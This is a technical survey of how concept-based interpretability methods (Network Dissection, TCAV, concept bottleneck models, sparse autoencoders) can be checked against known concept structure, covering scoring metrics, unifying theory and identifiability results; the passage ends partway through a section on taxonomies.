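# Evaluating concept-based interpretability methods against known concept structure

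## What concept-based methods claim and how a claim can be checked

Concept-based interpretability describes what a neural network represents in terms people already use, such as "striped", "has a beak" or "rude service". Its methods produce claims about a network, such as that a unit detects stripes or that a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. These claims are easy to make but hard to check, because training forms the network's internal parts without recording what they mean.

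A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activation, with one number per unit (or neuron), and the next layer computes its own numbers from these. A layer with 512 units thus places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space, so we can describe directions in that space as well as single units. Many older explanation methods ignored the layers and marked the pixels that most affected the output. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) object in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a location alone may explain little. For example, highlighting a bird's head doesn't show whether the beak, the colour or the eye mattered.

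Formally, a concept is a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Concepts also constrain one another. A head is part of a person (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*), so a network that detects a head should also detect a person. Ground truth about concepts therefore includes the relations between them as well as the label on each input.

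### Network Dissection and the overlap scores

The simplest candidate for the seat of a concept is a single unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested units of image networks against Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. In a convolutional network a unit produces a small map of activations, one for each position in the picture. For each unit $k$ the method sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarges the map to the size of the picture $x$, and keeps the region above the threshold as a mask $M_k(x)$. It then compares the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$, summing over all pictures:

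$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is one of four scores that recur throughout the field, and one example can illustrate all four. In a set of 100 images, 20 are striped. A unit fires on 25 of the images, and 15 of those are striped.

- Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on striped images: 15/25 = 0.60.
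- Recall is the share of the striped images on which the unit fires: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.
- IoU divides the 15 hits by the 30 images that are striped, make the unit fire, or both: 0.50.

Plain accuracy would flatter the unit here. It gets 85 images right, but a unit that never fired would get 80.

A wrong description can still have perfect precision or perfect recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". But "animal" also has a precision of 1, since every firing falls on an animal, and "dog" also has a recall of 1, since the unit fires on every dog. IoU is 0.50 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". (The paper uses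 the names precision and recall the other way round, because it treats the description as a prediction of the unit.) A common check is to show people the images on which a unit fires most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only precision, so it cannot catch a description that is too broad.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector when its IoU exceeded 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. However, scores are low partly because of the mask. A unit that fires at 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them. The ranking of networks also stayed the same when Bau and colleagues changed the threshold. Human ratings are a better measure of label quality. In the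 last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively.

In the same study, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of a layer, which mixes its units together. They noted that the next layer can undo the rotation, so that the network computes exactly the same outputs. However, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Alignment between concepts and single units is therefore a real property of the trained layer, but it cannot be inferred from the network's outputs.

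### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a concept along any direction in a layer, so it need not sit on one unit. To find the direction for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for pictures of striped things from its activations for random pictures. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

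Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, then measures whether the direction matters to a class. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of picture $x$ and $s_k$ for the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$, say "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla s_k(a(x))\cdot v,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

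Here $X_k$ is the set of inputs in the class, so a TCAV score of 0.9 means that a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures. TCAV counts only the sign of each change, so it gives a 1 whether the class score rises slightly or sharply on every picture.

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the CAV training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, "dotted" scored high for the zebra class but failed this test.

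Kim and colleagues also built an early test in which the right answer was approximately known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these pictures, varying how often the caption matched the picture. To find out which cue each network had learned to use, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV scores for the picture concept followed that accuracy closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps, which explain a prediction by marking pixels, named the more important cue correctly 52% of the time, which is about chance. Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate, because high accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the picture alone, but it might still use the caption when both are present.

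### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the form

$$\hat y=f(g(x))$$

where $g$ predicts a list of named concepts from the input and $f$ predicts the label from those concepts alone. One can train the two parts separately, with $f$ learning from the true concepts; in sequence, with $f$ learning from the predictions of $g$; or jointly, with a weight that balances errors on the concepts against errors on the label. All three require concept labels for the training data.

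The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the best bottleneck models predicted the severity grade with an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of pictures and the ordinary network 17.5%. A person can also overwrite a predicted concept and see how the label changes. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

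This guarantees that the label depends only on the numbers in the bottleneck, but not that those numbers represent the named concepts. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, supplying the true concept values made the x-ray predictions slightly worse, so $f$ evidently depended on something other than the named concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists the general problem, leakage of undesired information through the bottleneck, as a known weakness.

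### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Network Dissection, TCAV and CBMs start from a predefined list of concepts, whereas unsupervised methods start from the activations and name the concepts last. Early unsupervised methods clustered activations or factorised a matrix of them, at the risk, as Lee and colleagues note, of finding groups that nobody can interpret. Much of the current work uses sparse autoencoders, whose design is motivated by a hypothesis called superposition.

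A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass five features (the true directions from which activations are built) through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A single unit in such a layer responds to several unrelated features, which would explain why so many units in language models are hard to describe.

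*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why features are easier to recover when they are rarely active. Three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, then recovers the features exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, and the result is identical to that of an input with no active features.

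Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from such toys to real networks. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the hypothesis as their premise. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assume that each activation $a$ is a weighted sum of a few unknown features, and train a second, small network to rebuild it:

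$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=W^{\top}z,\qquad \mathrm{loss}=\|a-\hat a\|^2+\alpha\sum_i |z_i|$$

The rows of $W$, each of length one, form the dictionary, which usually has more entries than the layer has units. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Training is meant to give each true feature its own latent, but no term of the loss refers to the true features, which are unknown.

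Cunningham and colleagues had to judge the result indirectly. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts on which it fired, then used the description to predict its firing on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual firing. Latents scored higher than single units and several classical decompositions in early layers, but had little advantage in the last layers. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One latent fired only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the network's prediction of a following "s", which was encouraging. But it missed some apostrophes, which other latents covered in other contexts. Later work describes a related failure, absorption, in which a general latent does not fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead.

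### Reading, use and the network's own dictionary

Researchers use these methods to make three claims of different strength: that a concept can be read from the activations, that the network uses the concept to produce its output, and that a dictionary found without labels consists of the network's own concepts. They often support one of these claims with evidence for another.

Checking that a concept is readable requires inputs with correct labels and a probe, which is a small model trained to predict the label from the activation. It also requires a baseline, because a strong enough probe can succeed by memorising. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes Hewitt and Liang's remedy, which is to give every word a random label, train the probe on those labels as well, and compare the two accuracies. The difference can be small.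 In one layer that Voita and Titov examined, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real linguistic labels and 91.9% on the random ones. The length of the code needed to transmit the labels with the help of the activations differed much more, at 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

A concept can be present in a representation even if a linear probe for it scores poorly. Shi and colleagues consider two rare features that share a single dimension in opposite directions. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe explains exactly half the variance of each, however rare they are.

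A concept that can be read from a network's activations may still play no part in its output. In controlled tests with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not need it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may instead detect something correlated with the concept, such as word frequency when the concept is part of speech. Showing that the network uses a property requires changing the activations and measuring the effect. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls for a task that the network performs well and could not perform without the property, and an intervention that removes the property from the activations. If performance then drops, the network was relying on what the intervention removed.

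An intervention that changes a network's output can still mislead about how the network works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the edited direction is the sum of two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit carries the signal from the first part into the second and so changes the answer by a route the network never uses on its own. The opposite error also occurs. If a network has two routes for the same information, cutting one may change nothing even though the network uses that route. Checking a claim of use properly requires knowing what drives the output, and by which route if the claim names one.

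The claim that a dictionary contains the directions the network itself uses needs the most evidence. A trained network does not come with a list of its true directions to check the dictionary against. Good reconstruction is not enough to support the claim, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. High interpretability scores are not enough either. Shi and colleagues report work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Usefulness is also insufficient evidence, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, a latent can steer a model's behaviour even when the account of what it does inside the model is wrong.

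### Where the ground truth comes from

Researchers don't know in advance which concepts an ordinary network represents, so they test methods in settings where at least some of the concepts are known. The settings where more is known tend to be less realistic. With artificial activations, researchers know every true direction, but the activations don't come from a trained network. Working language models are what people want to understand, but only a few of their variables are known.

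| Source of ground truth | Known beforehand | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The assumptions from which a proof starts | Whether a method could succeed at all under those assumptions |
| Annotated data with a taxonomy | Human labels, and relations such as "a dog is an animal" | Reading |
| Artificial activations | The true directions and their strength on every input | The dictionary |
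| Generated inputs | The settings from which a program made each image, text or puzzle | Reading; also use, if the task cannot be solved without those settings |
| Edited inputs | The one attribute that differs between two versions of an input | Use |
| Causal models of text | What follows in a text from a change in one concept | Use, including the size of the effect |
| Trained networks with known variables | Some of the quantities the network computes | All three, for those quantities |

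Annotated data need particular care because a network may not divide the world the way a taxonomy does. Lee and colleagues compared two hierarchies of image classes. The one from WordNet, a lexical database, groups animals by zoology. The other, obtained by clustering concept vectors from the last layer of an image network, groups them by the look of the backgrounds they usually appear against. A method that reported the second hierarchy would score badly against WordNet even though it described the network correctly.

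## Theory that describes the methods in one mathematical language

Network Dissection, TCAV, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders each introduced their own vocabulary and scores. Since 2023, several groups have rewritten such methods as cases of one scheme, so that a theorem about the scheme holds for every method that fits it. The main theorems give conditions under which a set of concepts retains the information needed for the network's predictions. However, a short algebraic argument shows that good outputs cannot determine whether the concepts are the right ones.

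### Extraction as dictionary learning, importance as attribution

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) splits a concept-based method into two steps. Extraction finds concept directions in the activations, and importance scoring measures how much each concept contributes to a class.

For extraction, put the activations of many pictures of one class into a matrix $A$, one row per picture. The task is to find a dictionary $W$, whose rows are the concept directions, and a matrix of codes $Z$, which records how much of each direction every picture contains, so that their product comes close to $A$:

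$$\min_{Z,W}\ \|A-ZW\|^2$$

Without further conditions this problem has many solutions. Familiar techniques differ in the conditions they add.

| Technique | Added condition | What a concept then is |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The centre of a cluster of activations |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are at right angles | A direction along which the activations vary |
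| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Neither $Z$ nor $W$ has negative entries | A part that can be added but never subtracted |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes $Z$, with few non-zero entries per row | A direction that few inputs need |

Fel and colleagues applied PCA, NMF and K-means to the last layer of ResNet-50, an image network. PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error, at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and K-means at 0.66. But when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures, PCA's directions changed the most, with a score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means. PCA can also miss a feature that appears in every picture of a class, such as a dog's head, because a constant feature adds nothing to the variation.

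A concept that helps reconstruct the activations, such as the grass in pictures of St Bernards, may not affect the prediction. To score importance, Fel and colleagues treat the class score as a function of the codes and apply attribution methods developed for pixels. TCAV's directional derivative becomes the gradient of the score with respect to one code. Occlusion sets a code to zero and measures the change in the score. This approach gave them seven importance measures that were new to concept-based methods.

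In the layer just before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept adds a fixed amount regardless of the other concepts. A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance and measures how fast the score falls. Fel and colleagues prove that, for this layer, no ranking makes the score fall faster than the rankings given by occlusion and three other importance measures. The proof assumes that the deletion test is a good test of faithfulness, which is an empirical question.

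### Splitting the network at a layer

The factorisation $A\approx ZW$ has no obvious place for concepts that people define in advance. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, start one step earlier and so cover both kinds of method. They split the network $f$ at a chosen layer:

$$f=g\circ h,\qquad a=h(x),\qquad f(x)=g(a)$$

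The front part $h$ turns the input into an activation, and the back part $g$ turns the activation into the output. (In the formula for concept bottleneck models above, $g$ stood for the front part.) A concept extractor is a function $e$ from activations to values between 0 and 1. Applying it after $h$ gives a function from inputs to values between 0 and 1, which is a concept by definition.

Kůr and colleagues split the extractor into two functions, $e=\sigma\circ\pi$. The probe $\pi$ produces a representation of the concept, which may be a number, a vector or a map with one value per position in the image. The function $\sigma$ reduces this representation to a single degree to which the concept is present. The split is useful because a representation often contains more information than the degree of presence. For example, a map for "wheel" also shows where the wheel is.

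Methods that discover concepts have many probes, which together form an encoder $E=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k)$. They usually also have a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the activation from the representations, and the pair $(E, D)$ is called a concept autoencoder.

| Method | Probe $\pi_i(a)$ | Function $\sigma_i$ | Decoder $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | $v\cdot a+\beta$, with $v$ the concept activation vector | 1 if positive, otherwise 0 | None |
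| CBM that passes on probabilities | The $i$-th entry of $a$ | Leaves the value as it is | Leaves $a$ as it is |
| CBM that passes on raw scores | The $i$-th entry of $a$ | Squeezes the score into the range 0 to 1 | Leaves $a$ as it is |
| ICE, based on NMF | A map of non-negative coefficients for direction $i$ | None specified | Weighted sum of directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot a+b_i)$ | None specified | Weighted sum of directions plus a constant |

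In TCAV, the extractor outputs 1 when the activation lies on the striped side of the classifier's boundary. In a CBM, the chosen layer already consists of the concepts, so the probe only has to pick out an entry. The scheme also distinguishes two similar kinds of CBM, those that pass raw scores to the label predictor and those that pass probabilities. Raw scores give the predictor finer information than the probabilities a person reads, because all large scores turn into probabilities near 1.

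Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) fits a non-negative dictionary to the non-negative activations from every position in the images of one class. For a new image, it holds the dictionary fixed and looks for the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the activation at each position. The probe for one concept returns the coefficients of that concept's direction at all positions, and ICE displays them as a highlighted region. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results.

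### From reconstruction to outputs and attributions

Let $\hat a=D(E(a))$ be the rebuilt activation and $f_A(x)=g(\hat a)$ the output of the network when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Kůr and colleagues compare functions by their root mean squared difference (RMSE) over the inputs, and define three errors:

- Reconstruction error, RE, is the difference between $a$ and $\hat a$.
- Fidelity error, FE, is the difference between $f(x)$ and $f_A(x)$.
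- Model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest difference from $f(x)$ that any function of the concept representations $E(a)$ can achieve.

To relate them, suppose that $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so that moving an activation by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Then for every input

$$\|f(x)-f_A(x)\|=\|g(a)-g(\hat a)\|\le L\,\|a-\hat a\|$$

Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the root gives FE ≤ L · RE. The completeness error needs one further observation. Decoding the concepts and then applying $g$ is itself a function of $E(a)$, so the best such function does at least as well. Hence

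$$\mathrm{MCE}\le\mathrm{FE}\le L\cdot\mathrm{RE}$$

With a constant of 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the output error and the completeness error are each at most 0.2. These are averages, so a single input can have a larger error.

The bound is loose in practice. Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of autoencoder to ResNet-50 and found that the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. At those ratios, the bound of 0.2 in the example would correspond to an error of about 0.05 or 0.02. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the output.

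The argument for attributions is similar. An attribution assigns every concept a contribution $\varphi_i(x)$ to a class score. Attributions are complete if the contributions and a baseline $b$, the score when all concepts are zero, add up to the network's output. Write $f_\varphi(x)=b+\sum_i\varphi_i(x)$. The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

$$\mathrm{RMSE}(f,f_\varphi)\le\mathrm{RMSE}(f,f_A)+\mathrm{RMSE}(f_A,f_\varphi)$$

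The left side is the attribution error. The right side contains the fidelity error and the additivity error, which measures how far the contributions are from adding up, even for the rebuilt network.

The additivity error is zero if $g\circ D$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept representations. Adding a concept to the baseline (insertion), removing it from the full set (occlusion) and multiplying its value by the gradient then all give that concept's own term of the sum. This covers the common case of a linear decoder and a class score from the final linear layer, before the scores are converted to probabilities.

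A product of two concepts violates the condition. Let $g(D(z))=z_1z_2$, with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$, so that the output is 2 and the baseline is 0. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because adding either one alone leaves the output at 0. Occlusion gives each a contribution of 2, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. The contributions sum to 0 under insertion and 4 under occlusion, but the output is 2. Kůr and colleagues also bound the additivity error for curved functions, but in their test with a nonlinear decoder, the bound exceeded the actual attribution error by two to three orders of magnitude.

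Relations between concepts play no part in these theorems; frameworks that tie directions to an ontology add them.

### Concept cones

Sparse autoencoders and CBMs share another property, which Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use to compare them directly: their codes are never negative. With non-negative codes, a dictionary with directions $w_1,\dots,w_k$ can build only the vectors in its cone,

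$$C(W)=\Big\{\sum_i\alpha_i w_i\ :\ \alpha_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

If the directions are "right" and "up" in a plane, the cone is the upper right quarter. Rocchi and colleagues propose using the directions of a CBM as a partial reference for an SAE. For each CBM direction, they look for the closest combination of a few SAE directions with non-negative weights. Coverage is the share of the squared length of the CBM directions that these combinations reproduce. They do not require every SAE direction to match a CBM concept, because an SAE may well find concepts that nobody labelled.

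Coverage failed a basic sanity check because it was far higher for an SAE with random directions than for a trained one. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the random SAE had a coverage of 0.91 and the trained SAE 0.01. This is unsurprising, because a dictionary that points everywhere covers any reference, just as the directions right, left, up and down generate the whole plane. Rocchi and colleagues therefore combine coverage with other measures, such as the share of variance in the CBM's concept values that a linear function of the SAE's codes predicts. That share was 0.76 for the trained SAE and 0.20 for the random one. On a collection of bird photographs the shares were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.71, and a measure of how well individual concepts match was almost the same for both SAEs, at about 0.092.

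Comparing the two kinds of direction is also a problem because an SAE's directions add up to the activation, whereas a CBM's directions are used to read concepts from it. The two agree if the true directions are at right angles, but can differ otherwise. Suppose activations have the form $z_1(1,0)+z_2(0.6,0.8)$. Reading $z_1$ without interference from $z_2$ requires a direction at right angles to $(0.6,0.8)$, such as $(1,-0.75)$. This lies outside the cone of the true dictionary, whose vectors have no negative second coordinate. The closest vector in the cone is $(1,0)$, which gives a coverage of 0.64. An SAE that recovers the true dictionary can therefore score poorly against a CBM that reads the concepts perfectly, so Rocchi and colleagues are right to warn that a CBM is not a complete ground truth.

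### Why completeness does not establish correctness

Take a dictionary that rebuilds every activation perfectly, $a=W^\top z$, and any invertible matrix $M$. Then

$$a=W^\top z=(W^\top M)(M^{-1}z)$$

The columns of $W^\top M$ form a new dictionary of mixed directions, and the codes $M^{-1}z$ undo the mixing, so reconstruction stays perfect. The concepts also stay the same if $M$ only reorders or rescales the directions, but every concept changes if $M$ combines all the directions.

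Suppose a zebra score equals three times the code for "striped" plus the code for "hoofed". For a picture where both codes are 1, the contributions are 3 and 1. We can replace the two concept directions with their sum and their difference. The new codes are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones, so they equal 1 and 0. The score weights the new concepts by 4 and 2, which gives contributions of 4 and 0. Both explanations reconstruct the activation exactly and both add up to 4, but they differ in which concepts the network detected and how much each one mattered.

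All the errors in the theorems of Kůr and colleagues are the same for the two dictionaries, because mixing and unmixing cancel before the activation reaches $g$. A CBM's encoder and decoder leave the layer unchanged, so its fidelity and completeness errors are zero whatever its units have learned. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of concepts to a separate evaluation. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, built artificial activations from four known directions and obtained nearly zero loss with a dictionary that matched none of them.

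*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows that requiring the codes to be statistically independent does not prevent them from mixing the underlying factors. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object, changes only one coordinate. If two independent factors both follow the standard normal distribution, rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are also independent and normal, but each depends on both factors. The paper proves that for any distribution with two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors and leave their distribution unchanged. The data look the same whether they are described by the original factors or the mixed ones, so no method that uses only the data can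 determine which description is disentangled.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data and models, so it does not rule out methods that make further assumptions about both. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

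### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity is one such assumption, and it rules out many mixtures. In the zebra example, an input that is striped but not hoofed has one active code in the original dictionary and two in the mixed one. An input that is hoofed but not striped gets a negative code in the mixed dictionary. The question is under what conditions sparsity makes a dictionary identifiable, meaning that every other dictionary that fits the data under the same conditions matches it except in order and scale.

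*Position* (2025), which argues for judging SAEs by whether they find the same features each time, summarises the classical conditions for uniqueness. The easier problem is to find the codes when the dictionary is known. If two different codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation, subtracting them gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions, is greater than $2k$. Three directions at 120° in a plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active entry are unique. Codes with two active entries are not unique if negative values are allowed, because the first two directions add up to the negative of the third. If the dictionary is unknown, the codes must also be diverse enough to reveal each direction.

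An SAE may have the right directions and still produce the wrong codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example in which three features share two dimensions and two of the features point in opposite directions. The three features' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE's codes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. An input with true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produces the same activation, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. Cui and colleagues prove that the errors disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as features, and no two feature directions have a positive overlap, the best solution is unique up to the order of the latents.

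Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per input, and more features than dimensions. They prove that the features are identifiable if the following conditions hold:

- Codes are non-negative, and the number of features active on one input stays below a fixed limit.
- A feature that is present has a substantial strength on average.
- The directions are nearly at right angles.
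- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

One ambiguity remains because a larger dictionary may split a feature into several. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, a particular training procedure finds all the features. In their simulations with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt n$ is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

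The limit on co-occurrence excludes ordinary relations between concepts. Every input that contains a dog contains an animal, so the share is 100%, whatever the number of features. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, an SAE might still recover both concepts, though this is no longer guaranteed. Tang and colleagues prove that such hierarchies create solutions that show absorption and at which training can stall. In their example of stalling, which has two features and two latents, one latent fires for both features and the other never fires. Small changes to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, although a solution with zero loss exists.

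*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies whether two training runs on the same data produce nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. This can be measured without knowing the true features, and if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. The codes must be checked separately because Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, different encoders reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on the same input.

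They also prove that two runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes if four conditions hold. Reconstruction error must be low. Directions that occur on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, must be nearly at right angles. Latents must occur in varied combinations, and their strengths must also vary. The theorem builds on a classical requirement that covers every possible combination of directions, which is infeasible to check for a large dictionary. Restricting the requirement to combinations that actually occur makes it measurable.

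Nelson and colleagues modified the standard SAE to meet these conditions more closely. On artificial data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this raised the average similarity between matched directions from two runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the modified SAE scored 0.80 and the standard SAE 0.81. The sets of active latents overlapped with an IoU of 0.38 for the modified SAE and 0.40 for the standard one. A simpler variant, whose only change was to allow negative codes, reached 0.63. Either real activations violate the assumptions or training does not find the solutions to which the theorem applies. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because the modified SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the standard one.

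Stability also does not prove that a dictionary is correct. The condition on combinations requires that, for each latent, two inputs can share only that active latent. A correct "dog" latent fails this condition because two dogs also share "animal". A dictionary with absorption, in which the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, can pass. Two runs may therefore produce the same incorrect hierarchy.

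### Alignment with a human vocabulary

Even when a direction is uniquely determined, a person still has to name it. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, ask when a person can safely transfer the names of familiar concepts to the coordinates of a representation. They imagine someone who turns knobs that each control one factor of the input, such as an object's size or colour, and watches how the representation changes. If turning the size knob moves one coordinate in an orderly way, the person can call that coordinate "size".

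Alignment has two requirements. Each coordinate must depend on only one factor, apart from independent noise, and on average it must rise or fall steadily with that factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, so disentanglement alone does not guarantee alignment. For example, a coordinate that depends only on size is disentangled even if it has one value for both small and large objects and another for medium ones, but nobody could tell from it whether an object is small or large.

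Alignment also rules out leakage. Marconato and colleagues consider a model that learned the concepts "shape" and "size" from labelled pictures of simple figures. If a classifier can use these two concepts to tell whether a figure is near the top right or the bottom left corner, the concepts must contain information about position. High accuracy on the shape and size labels would not reveal this. Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much better the best classifier using the concepts does than the best guess without them, and prove that it is zero if the concepts carry no information about the excluded factors, such as position.

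Alignment is simplest to test when each factor can change without affecting the others. "Dog" and "animal" don't meet this condition, because turning off "animal" also turns off "dog". Marconato and colleagues extend their definition of alignment to blocks of related concepts and to concepts that influence one another, but in these cases it is no longer enough to change one factor and watch one coordinate. The vocabulary also depends on the person. "Intraepithelial" may be indispensable in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient, so the same representation can be aligned for the doctor and not for the patient.

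## Annotated images and a taxonomy of concepts

Network Dissection compared each unit with every human label separately, ignoring how the labels relate to each other. A taxonomy adds these relations. Researchers often use WordNet, which groups words by sense and links each sense to more general ones. For example, a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and a carnivore is an animal. These links let researchers test a network for concepts that nobody annotated, and distinguish a label that is slightly too narrow from one that is wrong.

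### Testing "animal" with only dogs and cats labelled

Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat single units and CAVs as cases of one thing, a neural direction. A direction $d$ consists of a layer and a vector $v$ with one weight per unit. At each position $p$ in a picture $x$, it combines the activations $a(x)_p$ of the layer's units and fires if the result is positive:

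$$A_d(x)_p=v\cdot a(x)_p+\beta,\qquad M_d(x)_p=1\ \text{ if }\ A_d(x)_p>0$$

If $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the direction is a single unit. Training $v$ and the constant $\beta$ to reproduce the region $L_c$ that people marked for a concept $c$ instead gives a CAV that works position by position. In both cases, a score such as IoU measures how well the mask $M_d$ matches $L_c$.

The taxonomy supplies regions for concepts without labels. Every pixel that shows a dog also shows an animal, so the mask of a parent concept is the union of its children's masks:

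$$L_{\text{animal}}(x)=L_{\text{dog}}(x)\cup L_{\text{cat}}(x)$$

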